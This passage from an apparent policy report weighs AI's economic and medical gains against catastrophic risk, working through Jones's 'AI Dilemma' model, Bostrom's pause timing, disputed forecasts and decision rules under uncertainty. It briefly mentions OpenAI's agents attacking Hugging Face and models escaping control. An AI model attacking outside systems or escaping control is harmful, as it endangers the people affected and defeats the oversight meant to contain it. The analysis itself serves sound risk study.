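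Firms can build most specialised products by adapting an existing model rather than training a new frontier one, but they need access to a model on terms they can rely on. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June order against Fable 5, had built its business on a model that became unavailable overnight. Customers of a company like that are safer if it can switch to another supplier. Price figures do not capture this benefit of having several developers.

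The largest gains probably depend on the firms and workers that use AI. At some firms, programmers now write code faster than anyone can finish it. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises these firms to make teams smaller and move people to later stages of the work, such as releasing and maintaining products. Each company has to work out these changes for itself, as with factory electrification. Workers also experiment on their own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* includes firms that have not adopted AI but whose workers use it for their tasks, which may help explain why surveys of people find more use than surveys of businesses. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of individuals who used generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025, when about 18% of firms reported using AI.

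Large companies are well ahead in adopting AI. Among businesses in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 52% of large firms used AI in 2025, against 20% of all firms. The OECD expects these shares to reach more than 80% for large firms and about 45% for all firms by 2030 unless governments do more to help, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). A government that wants more of the gains could therefore do a lot by helping small firms use existing models, without speeding up the development of more advanced ones.

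The evidence suggests which sources of the gains matter most, but not the exact share from each. Wide use matters most, because a model adds little until organisations rearrange their work around it. A handful of competing suppliers matters too, mainly for price and security of supply. A sixth or seventh frontier lab probably adds much less, unless it offers something the others refuse to, such as open weights that customers can adapt and run themselves.

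### Gains that output figures miss

National output measures what people pay for, so it misses much of the value of finding a cancer early or getting a free translation. There is better evidence for some of these benefits than for the growth forecasts.

The strongest evidence of gains comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In the AI-supported group, 29% more cancers were detected and radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. Later results showed that no more cancers appeared between screenings in that group than in the other. It will take longer to learn whether fewer women die. The software, Transpara, came from ScreenPoint Medical, a specialist Dutch company rather than a frontier lab. This is the clearest example of a gain that required a small developer but no large language model,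 so a pause at the frontier would not have delayed it.

The evidence from schools is thinner. World Bank researchers offered Nigerian secondary pupils six weeks of after-school sessions with a Microsoft chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Their scores improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the comparison group got no extra sessions, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional time with a teacher. In a Turkish high school, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it than pupils who had never used it. Those who practised with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help did about as well as pupils without AI. Both versions ran on the same model, so the difference came from how it was adapted for the classroom.

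Languages with few speakers online are the usual example of a need that large firms neglect, but the record is mixed. Meta released an open-weight translation model in 2022 that covered 200 languages, many of them African. Lelapa AI, a South African start-up, released a small model in 2024 for five African languages, including isiZulu and Hausa. Researchers usually judge such models by tests of translation or question answering, which don't measure whether a farmer got better advice or a patient understood a prescription. Nobody has yet measured those benefits well enough to compare them with the results of the Swedish trial. The best reason to expect them is that local groups can improve a large firm's open-weight model for their own language without paying to train one from scratch.

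## How much risk of catastrophe economic growth could justify

By the estimates above, a one-year pause at the frontier would reduce the later gains from AI by 5% to 23%. Most people would accept that loss to avoid a large chance of extinction, but not a tiny one. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, offered a way to work out how large the risk must be to justify the loss. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

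### The stopping rule

Jones imagines an AI that society can switch on and off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance d that the AI kills everyone. Society decides how many years, T, to run it, then switches it off for good and keeps the wealth. To simplify the mathematics, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once.

If consumption starts at c₀, it ends at c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−dT). Let u(c) be utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to

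e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future multiply this whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

Running the AI a little longer puts u(c) at risk with probability d, and raises consumption by a fraction g. The extra consumption is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Society should continue as long as this gain is larger than the expected loss, d × u(c). Rearranged, the rule is to continue while

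u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts those dollars into years of consumption. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times yearly consumption of $40,000.

Suppose economic growth, g, is 10% and the risk of catastrophe, d, is 1%, so that g/d is 10. The value of a year of life is now 6, which is less than 10, so society should start the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of another dollar, so the value of a year of life rises. Society should stop the AI when that value reaches 10.

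How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists often measure this with a risk-aversion parameter, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, when people are e⁴, or about 55, times richer. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

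When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7. Society therefore stops when people are only 57% richer, after 4.5 years and at a risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years at a risk of about 2%. All these results match the ones Jones reports.

The answer changes so much because γ determines whether utility has an upper limit. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so there is no limit. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never pass 7. Even infinite wealth would then improve life by only a sixth, while extinction would take away everything. Becoming 57% richer would already give people more than a third of that possible improvement.

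harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a pseudonymous blogger's post, puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5. In Jones's formula that gives about eight years and a risk of 8%. Either way, the one-in-three gamble that made the paper famous depends on an unusually strong taste for money.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5 and society should never start the AI, whatever γ is. Jones calls both values of d "completely made up". The value of life is also unsettled. In later work, Jones puts yearly consumption at $56,000, which lowers the value of a year of life to about 4.5 times consumption. An AI with a 2% yearly risk then becomes worth running for about five years if utility is logarithmic.

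### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI can lengthen life as well as raise incomes. Society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adoption carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

When γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10%, society should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 4.9%. If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling. But if the AI that brings 10% growth also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra dollars do.

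A lab that wants to justify a several-percent risk of catastrophe should therefore talk more about curing cancer than about growth. It would also have to show that the cure will come from the risky system. The Swedish breast-screening software came from a specialist company, so its benefits don't help justify the risk of building frontier systems.

### Buying safety with time or money

In Jones's first model, the economy grows only while the AI runs. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post for effective altruism readers, assumes instead that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In some cases, he finds that society should not run the AI at all.

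By a similar calculation, Jones's 4.5-year case is probably one of them. If γ is 2 and the future is discounted by 2% a year, the whole future is worth 325 years of today's consumption to each person, so a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 3.25 years. The AI raises annual growth from 2% to 10%, so running it for one year lets people consume about 8% more forever. That gain is worth only two years of today's consumption, so the expected loss exceeds the gain even in the first year.

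Tom Houlden also asks whether to wait while researchers make the AI safer. He first assumes that the AI brings 30% growth and that a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the safety gain was the larger of the two. When he let the planner choose the length of the pause, pauses were again rarely worthwhile in his published table. But in August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind that table, which had stopped at local optima and missed better answers. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table leaves out, so the table is not good evidence against a long pause.

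Houlden points out that a pause does nothing for safety unless people use it to do safety work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% chance of extinction about ten years from now. He also assumes that no amount of spending can remove half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP on safety work would remove half of the rest. On these assumptions, Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, even if they care only about people alive today. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

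Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk and for how much spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. Even 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, far more than safety researchers could use well at short notice. The estimates are better support for governments spending much more than they do now than for any particular figure.

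### The deaths that delay allows

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that much better medicine might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case for haste on these deaths. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of the technology. He now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

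He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them about 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the risk of immediate extinction is x, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

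These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom asks the better question of how long to wait while safety improves. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, so waiting another year makes sense only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5% of its current value. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's work then raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a 2.5% increase that roughly offsets the deaths. Bostrom finds that the best wait is about eight months.

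The 2.5% is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets it by giving everyone the same yearly chance of dying, but only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. Most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the lower rate, the best wait in the same example grows from eight months to roughly ten years. Old and sick people would still want an earlier launch than young ones, as Bostrom says, and a government that gives extra weight to the worst off would have some reason to launch sooner.

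Bostrom's advice on when to pause is stronger than his advice on how long. He thinks researchers will learn most once they can study the actual system, so he would move quickly until it exists and then pause before deploying it widely. If the risk fell very fast for the first few months and more slowly for the next year, the best pause would often last between a few months and a few years. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days also comes after training. It is short by this standard, but labs would repeat it with each major model.

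He also considers a lab that does not know how dangerous its system is. The lab runs a safety test each time its work has cut the risk by another fifth, and riskier systems fail more often. It does best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In one of his scenarios, the tests delay the average launch from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk slightly. Tests are therefore useful both to people who want haste and to people who want caution, but only if the lab is willing to act on a bad result.

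Bostrom warns that pauses may go wrong in practice. Pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or work could move to less careful developers. He says his calculations do not by themselves justify any policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent".

### Counting people who do not exist yet

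Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who have not been born, and this omission matters more than any of his numbers. A year's delay leads to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. If only they count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. But if 100 times as many people will live in the future as are alive today, and their lives count equally, a reduction of less than 0.01 points is enough. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future lives count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

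Jones's models treat a one in ten chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten, because each person faces the same odds. Many people think the difference is important. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that killing the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than killing the first 99%, since it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Anyone who agrees should accept much less risk than Jones's models would justify.

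Giving future people more weight can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With births unchanged, fewer deaths make the population grow faster, and someone who barely discounts the future gives the extra people almost full weight.

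The blogger harsimony shows how much the acceptable risk depends on how welfare rises with population. In a version of the model in which AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, society should accept a 52% risk if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people. If each extra person adds less than the one before, the figure drops to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the added value falls. If society took the 52% risk three times, humanity would have about an 11% chance of survival.

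A method that recommends accepting a 91% chance of extinction in return for longer lives is probably flawed. It counts a future person who is never born as the same kind of loss as a living person who dies, and it adds up those losses without limit. Bostrom's approach avoids this by giving unborn people no weight, which few parents would accept. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he describes his approach as one part of a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several ethical views. A government following this model could give some weight to the patients who would die during a delay and some to the generations that extinction would prevent, without letting either alone decide the policy. It would still have to choose the weights, which is a political decision.

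### Labs that decide for everyone

Jones's planner bears all the consequences of its choice, but most of the danger from a lab's choice falls on people outside it. Jones writes that an unregulated outcome is therefore almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement could make everyone better off.

Attitudes to risk differ too. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones thinks the people who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Poor countries may also accept more risk than rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger,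 since people who feel safer may launch sooner.

For a government regulating several labs, the relevant d is the risk that its rule would remove. If foreign labs caused half of a 1% yearly risk and ignored American law, stopping every American lab would remove at most 0.5 percentage points. Sacks's warning about China therefore weakens the case for acting alone, but it does not show that the risk from American labs is worth accepting.

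### What a given degree of haste requires

Jones says his results are not predictions or policy recommendations. They are most useful for working backwards from a policy of fast AI development to the beliefs that would justify it, so that its supporters have to state those beliefs. The table gives the highest yearly risk of extinction at which AI is worth running at all. It assumes that the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, that society discounts the future by 2% a year, that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and that AI does not lengthen life.

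| Growth that AI adds each year | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (about Acemoglu's forecast) | 0.014% | 0.008% | 0.005% |
| 1 point (the economists' rapid scenario) | 0.14% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 8 points (Jones's example) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 28 points (explosive growth) | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.5% |

Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spread over 20 years, 5% is about 0.26% a year. Someone who believes that figure should oppose running AI, at every value of γ in the table, if they expect it to add one point of growth, but should support it if they expect eight. Supporters of open entry who expect slow growth are consistent only if they also think the danger is very small, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. If AI also saved lives, people who care only about their own survival could accept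 extra yearly risk equal to the fall in the yearly death rate.

The same reasoning applies to a pause, which is a smaller decision than stopping for good. In the earlier example of a one-year pause, the United States would lose about $3.8 trillion in output over the first ten years in the fast case and about $80 billion in the slow case. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion. The pause would therefore be worth the lost output if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.11 percentage points in the fast case, or 0.002 points in the slow one. Counting losses after the tenth year would raise both thresholds, while counting lives abroad or in the future would lower them.

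Even the fast-case threshold is only about one chance in 900. Opponents of a pause can still argue that it would not make AI safer, that other countries would carry on, or that the danger is not that large. But they can't rely on the lost growth alone unless they expect much more of it than most economists do. The calculation requires an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the danger, and a government whose advisers cannot agree on one needs a different kind of rule.

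## How to choose when the probabilities are disputed

To apply Jones's rule, a government would have to know how much growth AI will bring and how likely it is to kill everyone. Well-informed people disagree widely about both. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing anyway, but they do not all lead to the same AI policy.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Some heads of frontier labs expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote most of the first draft of this report for RAND, an American research organisation, and researchers checked and revised it. The median forecast on the website Metaculus early this year was about 2033. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the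 median expert gave human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

Part of this gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that beats a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour, while Metaculus sets a lower bar. Wording alone can move an answer by decades. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. They gave full automation of all occupations an even chance only by 2116, although a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job. Definitions do not explain everything, since Sarma and colleagues report that people with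 similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Nobody has a track record of predicting an event that has never happened. In one study of 95 old predictions about AI, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from the amateurs'. But recent errors on narrower questions have mostly been underestimates of progress. This spring the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. These errors are a reason to expect powerful AI somewhat earlier than the median expert does, but someone who underestimates progress on software tests may still be right about how long AI will take to match whole professions.

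*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. Even for the next four years, it gives a range of outcomes. As quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the report considers it plausible that by 2030 progress could slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically" because AI speeds up AI research. It uses four OECD scenarios, which another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, summarises. They range from AI that stays unreliable and stops improving to AI that matches or surpasses people at the thinking involved in remote work and pursues broad goals by itself.

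Estimates of catastrophe vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI improves slowly, and at 1% and 10% if it improves rapidly. The estimate for 2030 changes more than tenfold with the speed of progress, which is also in dispute. Amodei's one in four chance of AI going "really, really badly" is more than ten times the experts' slow-progress estimate of 2% by 2100, though his phrase could cover outcomes that kill far fewer people.

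Discussion does not seem to close such gaps between estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

The wording of survey questions may also push risk estimates upwards. In the 2023 survey of researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics also declined for this reason, the results overstate how worried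 the field is.

High probability estimates can also be for smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But $100 billion in losses could count as catastrophic in that paper, while the institute's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

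*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Nordström does, that analysts cannot yet list what might go wrong with frontier AI. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to estimate how often a drug causes it. The paper proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible AI disasters and that insurers estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over central Atlanta. The proposed method would probably produce better estimates over time, but governments have to choose an AI policy before then.

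### Four rules and an invented example

The table below compares the three policies described earlier in three possible worlds. In the ordinary world, AI is about as important as earlier kinds of software. In the transformative world, it remakes the economy and people keep it under control. In the dangerous world, it can cause a catastrophe unless someone prevents it. The payoffs are in points of benefit to society and are invented only to show how the rules work.

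| Invented payoffs | Ordinary world | Transformative but manageable world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | 10 | 100 | −200 |
| Common pace | 7 | 80 | 20 |
| Readiness | 9 | 95 | −60 |

Slowing every lab gives up some of the gains in the first two worlds but prevents the disaster in the third. Readiness gives up very little of the gains, but in the third world the government uses its new powers too late to stop much of the damage.

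The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the *highest expected value*. This means multiplying each payoff by the probability of its world and adding up the results. Let p be the chance of the dangerous world, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two. The expected values are then:

- open entry: 55 − 255p
- common pace: 43.5 − 23.5p
- readiness: 52 − 112p

Open entry is best when p is below about 2%, readiness from there to about 10%, and a common pace above that. The median expert's estimates, 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, fall almost exactly on these boundaries. Two people who put the danger at 1% and 3% would choose different policies, even though no forecaster could show which of them is right.

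The thresholds also depend on the equal split between the ordinary and transformative worlds. If the only alternative to danger were the ordinary world, readiness would become better than open entry at a 0.7% chance of danger, and a common pace would become better than readiness at 2.4%. If the only alternative were the transformative world, these thresholds would be 3.4% and 15.8%. So people who expect little from AI should become cautious at lower probabilities of danger, as Jones's rule also implies. At Amodei's 25%, a common pace would be best in every case, while open entry would be best at a sceptic's 0.1%.

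A second rule ignores probabilities and picks the policy with the *best worst case*. The worst results in the table are −200 for open entry, −60 for readiness and 7 for a common pace, so the rule picks a common pace. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this approach in the 1940s. The strong precautionary principle is similar in that it forbids an activity that might cause grave harm until its backers show that it is safe. Many governments have accepted a much weaker version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. People who oppose what Thierer calls a "mother, may I" regime can accept this version.

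The worst-case rule would give up any possible gain for a better worst outcome. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds the rule's choices "often too conservative". Suppose Congress could freeze AI at today's level and so guarantee 8 points in every world. The rule would favor the freeze over a common pace because the worst outcome would be 8 points instead of 7, even though the freeze would give up 72 points in the transformative world. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related objection to the strong precautionary principle. Caution can also cause grave harm, for instance by delaying a cure, so the principle taken literally would forbid many precautions.

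The third rule picks the policy with the *smallest maximum regret*. Regret is the difference between what a policy delivers in a given world and what the best policy for that world would have delivered. The payoffs above give these regrets:

| Regret | Ordinary world | Transformative but manageable world | Dangerous world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | 0 | 0 | 220 | 220 |
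| Common pace | 3 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Readiness | 1 | 5 | 80 | 80 |

A common pace is again the best option under this rule. Because the rule includes missed gains as well as disasters, it avoids the mistake in the last example. The freeze would have a regret of 92 in the transformative world, so the rule would exclude it.

Climate researchers have used the regret rule on a problem with similar disagreements. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) created 100 models from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them and looked for the one with the smallest maximum regret. This favoured faster emissions cuts. The researchers averaged over uncertain quantities within each model as usual, but did not assign probabilities to the models. A government could likewise use measured probabilities for questions such as how often a filter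 fails, and keep Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI and Amodei's as separate models without deciding how likely each is to be right.

The fourth rule is to favour *robust* options, which give acceptable results across many scenarios. Its best-known version is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and others at RAND have developed since the early 1990s. They began with problems such as climate change and the transition of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies. Lempert and Popper say they look for actions that do a reasonable job compared with the alternatives "no matter what future comes to pass". Analysts use the method for water supplies, energy and coastal defences.

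Analysts can start with a proposed policy and run a computer model thousands or even millions of times under different assumptions, to find the conditions in which the policy fails, without trying to predict which conditions will occur. They then look for changes that would fix the failures and show decision-makers what each change would cost. In *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, Lempert (2014) argues that analysts should vary the ethical assumptions too. For AI, they might test a policy under both Bostrom's choice to count only people now alive and Parfit's concern for future generations.

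Suppose a policy's result is acceptable if it is at least half the best available in that world. Only a common pace passes in all three worlds, because open entry and readiness both fail in the dangerous one. The standard is a political judgement, and if a government insisted on 90% of the best result in every world, no policy would pass. The method is more useful for improving a policy than for ranking fixed ones. Here it shows that readiness fails only in the dangerous world, because the government acts too late there.

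Few people have yet applied the method to AI in any detail. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) uses it to criticise the labs' own safety policies, which mostly control what one company releases and offer much less once something has gone wrong and several companies and governments have to respond together. Joint emergency plans would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues say the same of technical expertise in government, the ability to test models, and systems for tracking what models can do. *Radical Optionality* also recommends most of these.

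### What a timely warning is worth

If the government learns of the danger early enough to use its new powers, the first table might show readiness yielding 10 in the dangerous world instead of −60. With that one change, readiness has the highest expected value when p is between about 1.4% and 46%. Open entry has the highest below that range, and a common pace has the highest above it. Readiness is also the choice under the other two rules, since its worst result is 9, against 7 for a common pace, and its largest regret falls to 10, against 20 for a common pace. Under the half-of-the-best standard, readiness and a common pace are both acceptable.

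So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about policy, because one expects a timely warning and the other doesn't. The more danger they see, the more reliable the warning has to be for readiness to have a higher expected value than a common pace. When p is 10%, even a 5% chance that the warning comes in time is enough. When p is 20%, the chance must be about two in three, and when p is 30%, it must be about 86%.

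The other two rules handle an unreliable warning badly. If analysts list a dangerous world with a warning and one without it as separate worlds, both rules go back to a common pace, however small the chance of missing the warning. Their advice therefore depends on how finely analysts divide the possibilities. The regret rule can also change its answer when someone adds an option that it would never choose. Suppose readiness yields 10 in the dangerous world, and Congress also considers a halt that yields 0 in the first two worlds and 40 in the dangerous one. The halt's largest regret is 100, so the rule rejects it. But because the halt is the best policy in the dangerous world, adding it raises the largest regret for readiness to 30, while the largest for a common pace stays at 20. The rule then switches from readiness to a common pace. These problems are a good reason to use the rules to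 test a policy rather than to make the decision.

Whether a warning comes in time depends on how quickly the danger develops and how quickly the government can act. Most of the experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a European survey, expect AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate over the next decade. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials would have to watch for these signs continuously, because a danger could develop entirely between annual reviews. They could wait for visible job losses before expanding retraining, as long as they had already built the programmes. But security measures should respond to what a model can do in the lab, before anyone sells it.

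Sarma and colleagues also warn against automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and people disagree about what it means when a model crosses one. This is a fair criticism of vague triggers, but it also strengthens the case for legally binding if-then rules, because no rule required officials to respond to any of these milestones.

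Amodei's waiting period could make a warning more useful by giving outsiders at least 60 days to find a problem and act on it. A government could therefore combine readiness with a mild common pace. The table leaves out this combination, and Robust Decision Making involves looking for such missing options.

### Option value and irreversible technology

Economists have explained more precisely why waiting for information can be worthwhile. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered projects that permanently destroy a natural area. If a society floods a valley to build a dam, it cannot get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. As long as it may learn more about the valley's worth, waiting has extra value, even if the dam looks worthwhile on average today. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the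 idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by building. It should therefore wait until the expected profit covers the value of that option as well as the cost of the factory.

The same reasoning applies to an open-weight model. Suppose that releasing one has a 90% chance of bringing 100 points of benefit and a 10% chance of causing 500 points of harm. (These numbers are invented too.) Releasing it now is worth

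0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Suppose instead that a year of study would show whether the model was safe, and that the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit. The lab would release the model only if it was safe, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 90 = 81

The option to wait is worth the difference, 41 points. But if nobody learned anything during the year and the lab released the model anyway, waiting would be worth only 31 points, less than releasing it at once. And if the lab could withdraw the model after 30 points of harm, releasing it immediately would be worth 87 points, more than waiting. So the argument for delay is strong only when the step is hard to reverse and the delay produces information.

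### Rinehart's case for delaying laws

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, turns the same idea against AI legislation. Rinehart responds to the common complaint that law moves more slowly than technology by arguing that in a new market it is often best to wait and see where problems arise. A legislature that waits can still regulate later, with better information. It gives up some of that flexibility when it passes a law, so the law's benefits have to outweigh the loss.

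Rinehart thinks AI would still be subject to law if governments waited. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to it, and points to existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He admits that businesses see the government's flexibility as uncertainty, which is why large technology companies often ask for a federal law. But he thinks states could leave everyone worse off by rushing to provide certainty. He would leave speculative risks to the federal government, and says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

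His argument applies well to detailed laws about uses of AI that are still changing, such as the one Colorado had to postpone. It also counts against some laws that opponents of regulation favour, such as a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which would commit the country before it knew what it needed.

Waiting for information works less well for catastrophic risks, because the option to regulate later is worth little once it is too late to act. Rinehart's emphasis on detection therefore supports spending money now on testing and reporting, as Winter and Bullock propose. He was also writing before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face this July. Waiting is useful only if governments are willing to act when some of the information arrives.

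### Which is harder to undo

Both arguments rely on the same mathematics, so the choice between them depends largely on whether an AI system or a law is harder to reverse, which varies from case to case. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and, three weeks later, on again, but nobody could do that with a model whose weights people had already copied. Statutes fall somewhere in between. A bad one can last for many years because Congress passes few laws, and the companies and officials who benefit from it will defend it.

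Legislators can make a law easier to undo by giving it an expiry date. If Congress required a 60-day wait but limited the rule to three years, it would lapse unless members voted to renew it. A developer cannot enforce an expiry date on model weights that others have downloaded, or take back a method it has published. But even a temporary law can do permanent harm. Patients may die because a treatment arrives late, and a country that loses its technical lead may not get it back.

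Sarma and colleagues warn that people easily overlook the harm a bad rule can do, and that a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any amount of caution. Both sides can test their arguments to some extent by considering option value, which means looking at what each step would make impossible later.

By that test, governments have good reason to make developers wait before releasing the weights of a model whose dangerous abilities no one has studied, or using it to build its successor. Developers could do either a few months later if the tests went well, but it might be impossible to recover weights that had been stolen or copied, or a model that had escaped control. The case for delay is much weaker for closed models that a company can withdraw, and for hospitals or schools that want to use existing models. Legislators should be similarly wary of permanent licences and bans,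 but they lose little flexibility by passing a short-lived rule that applies to a few labs.

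## Whether harms are learned by waiting or by use

The option value of waiting depends on how people learn about the dangers of AI. If the dangers come to light as time passes, a government can hold AI back and still learn about them, but if they come to light only when people use AI, holding it back prevents the government from learning about them.

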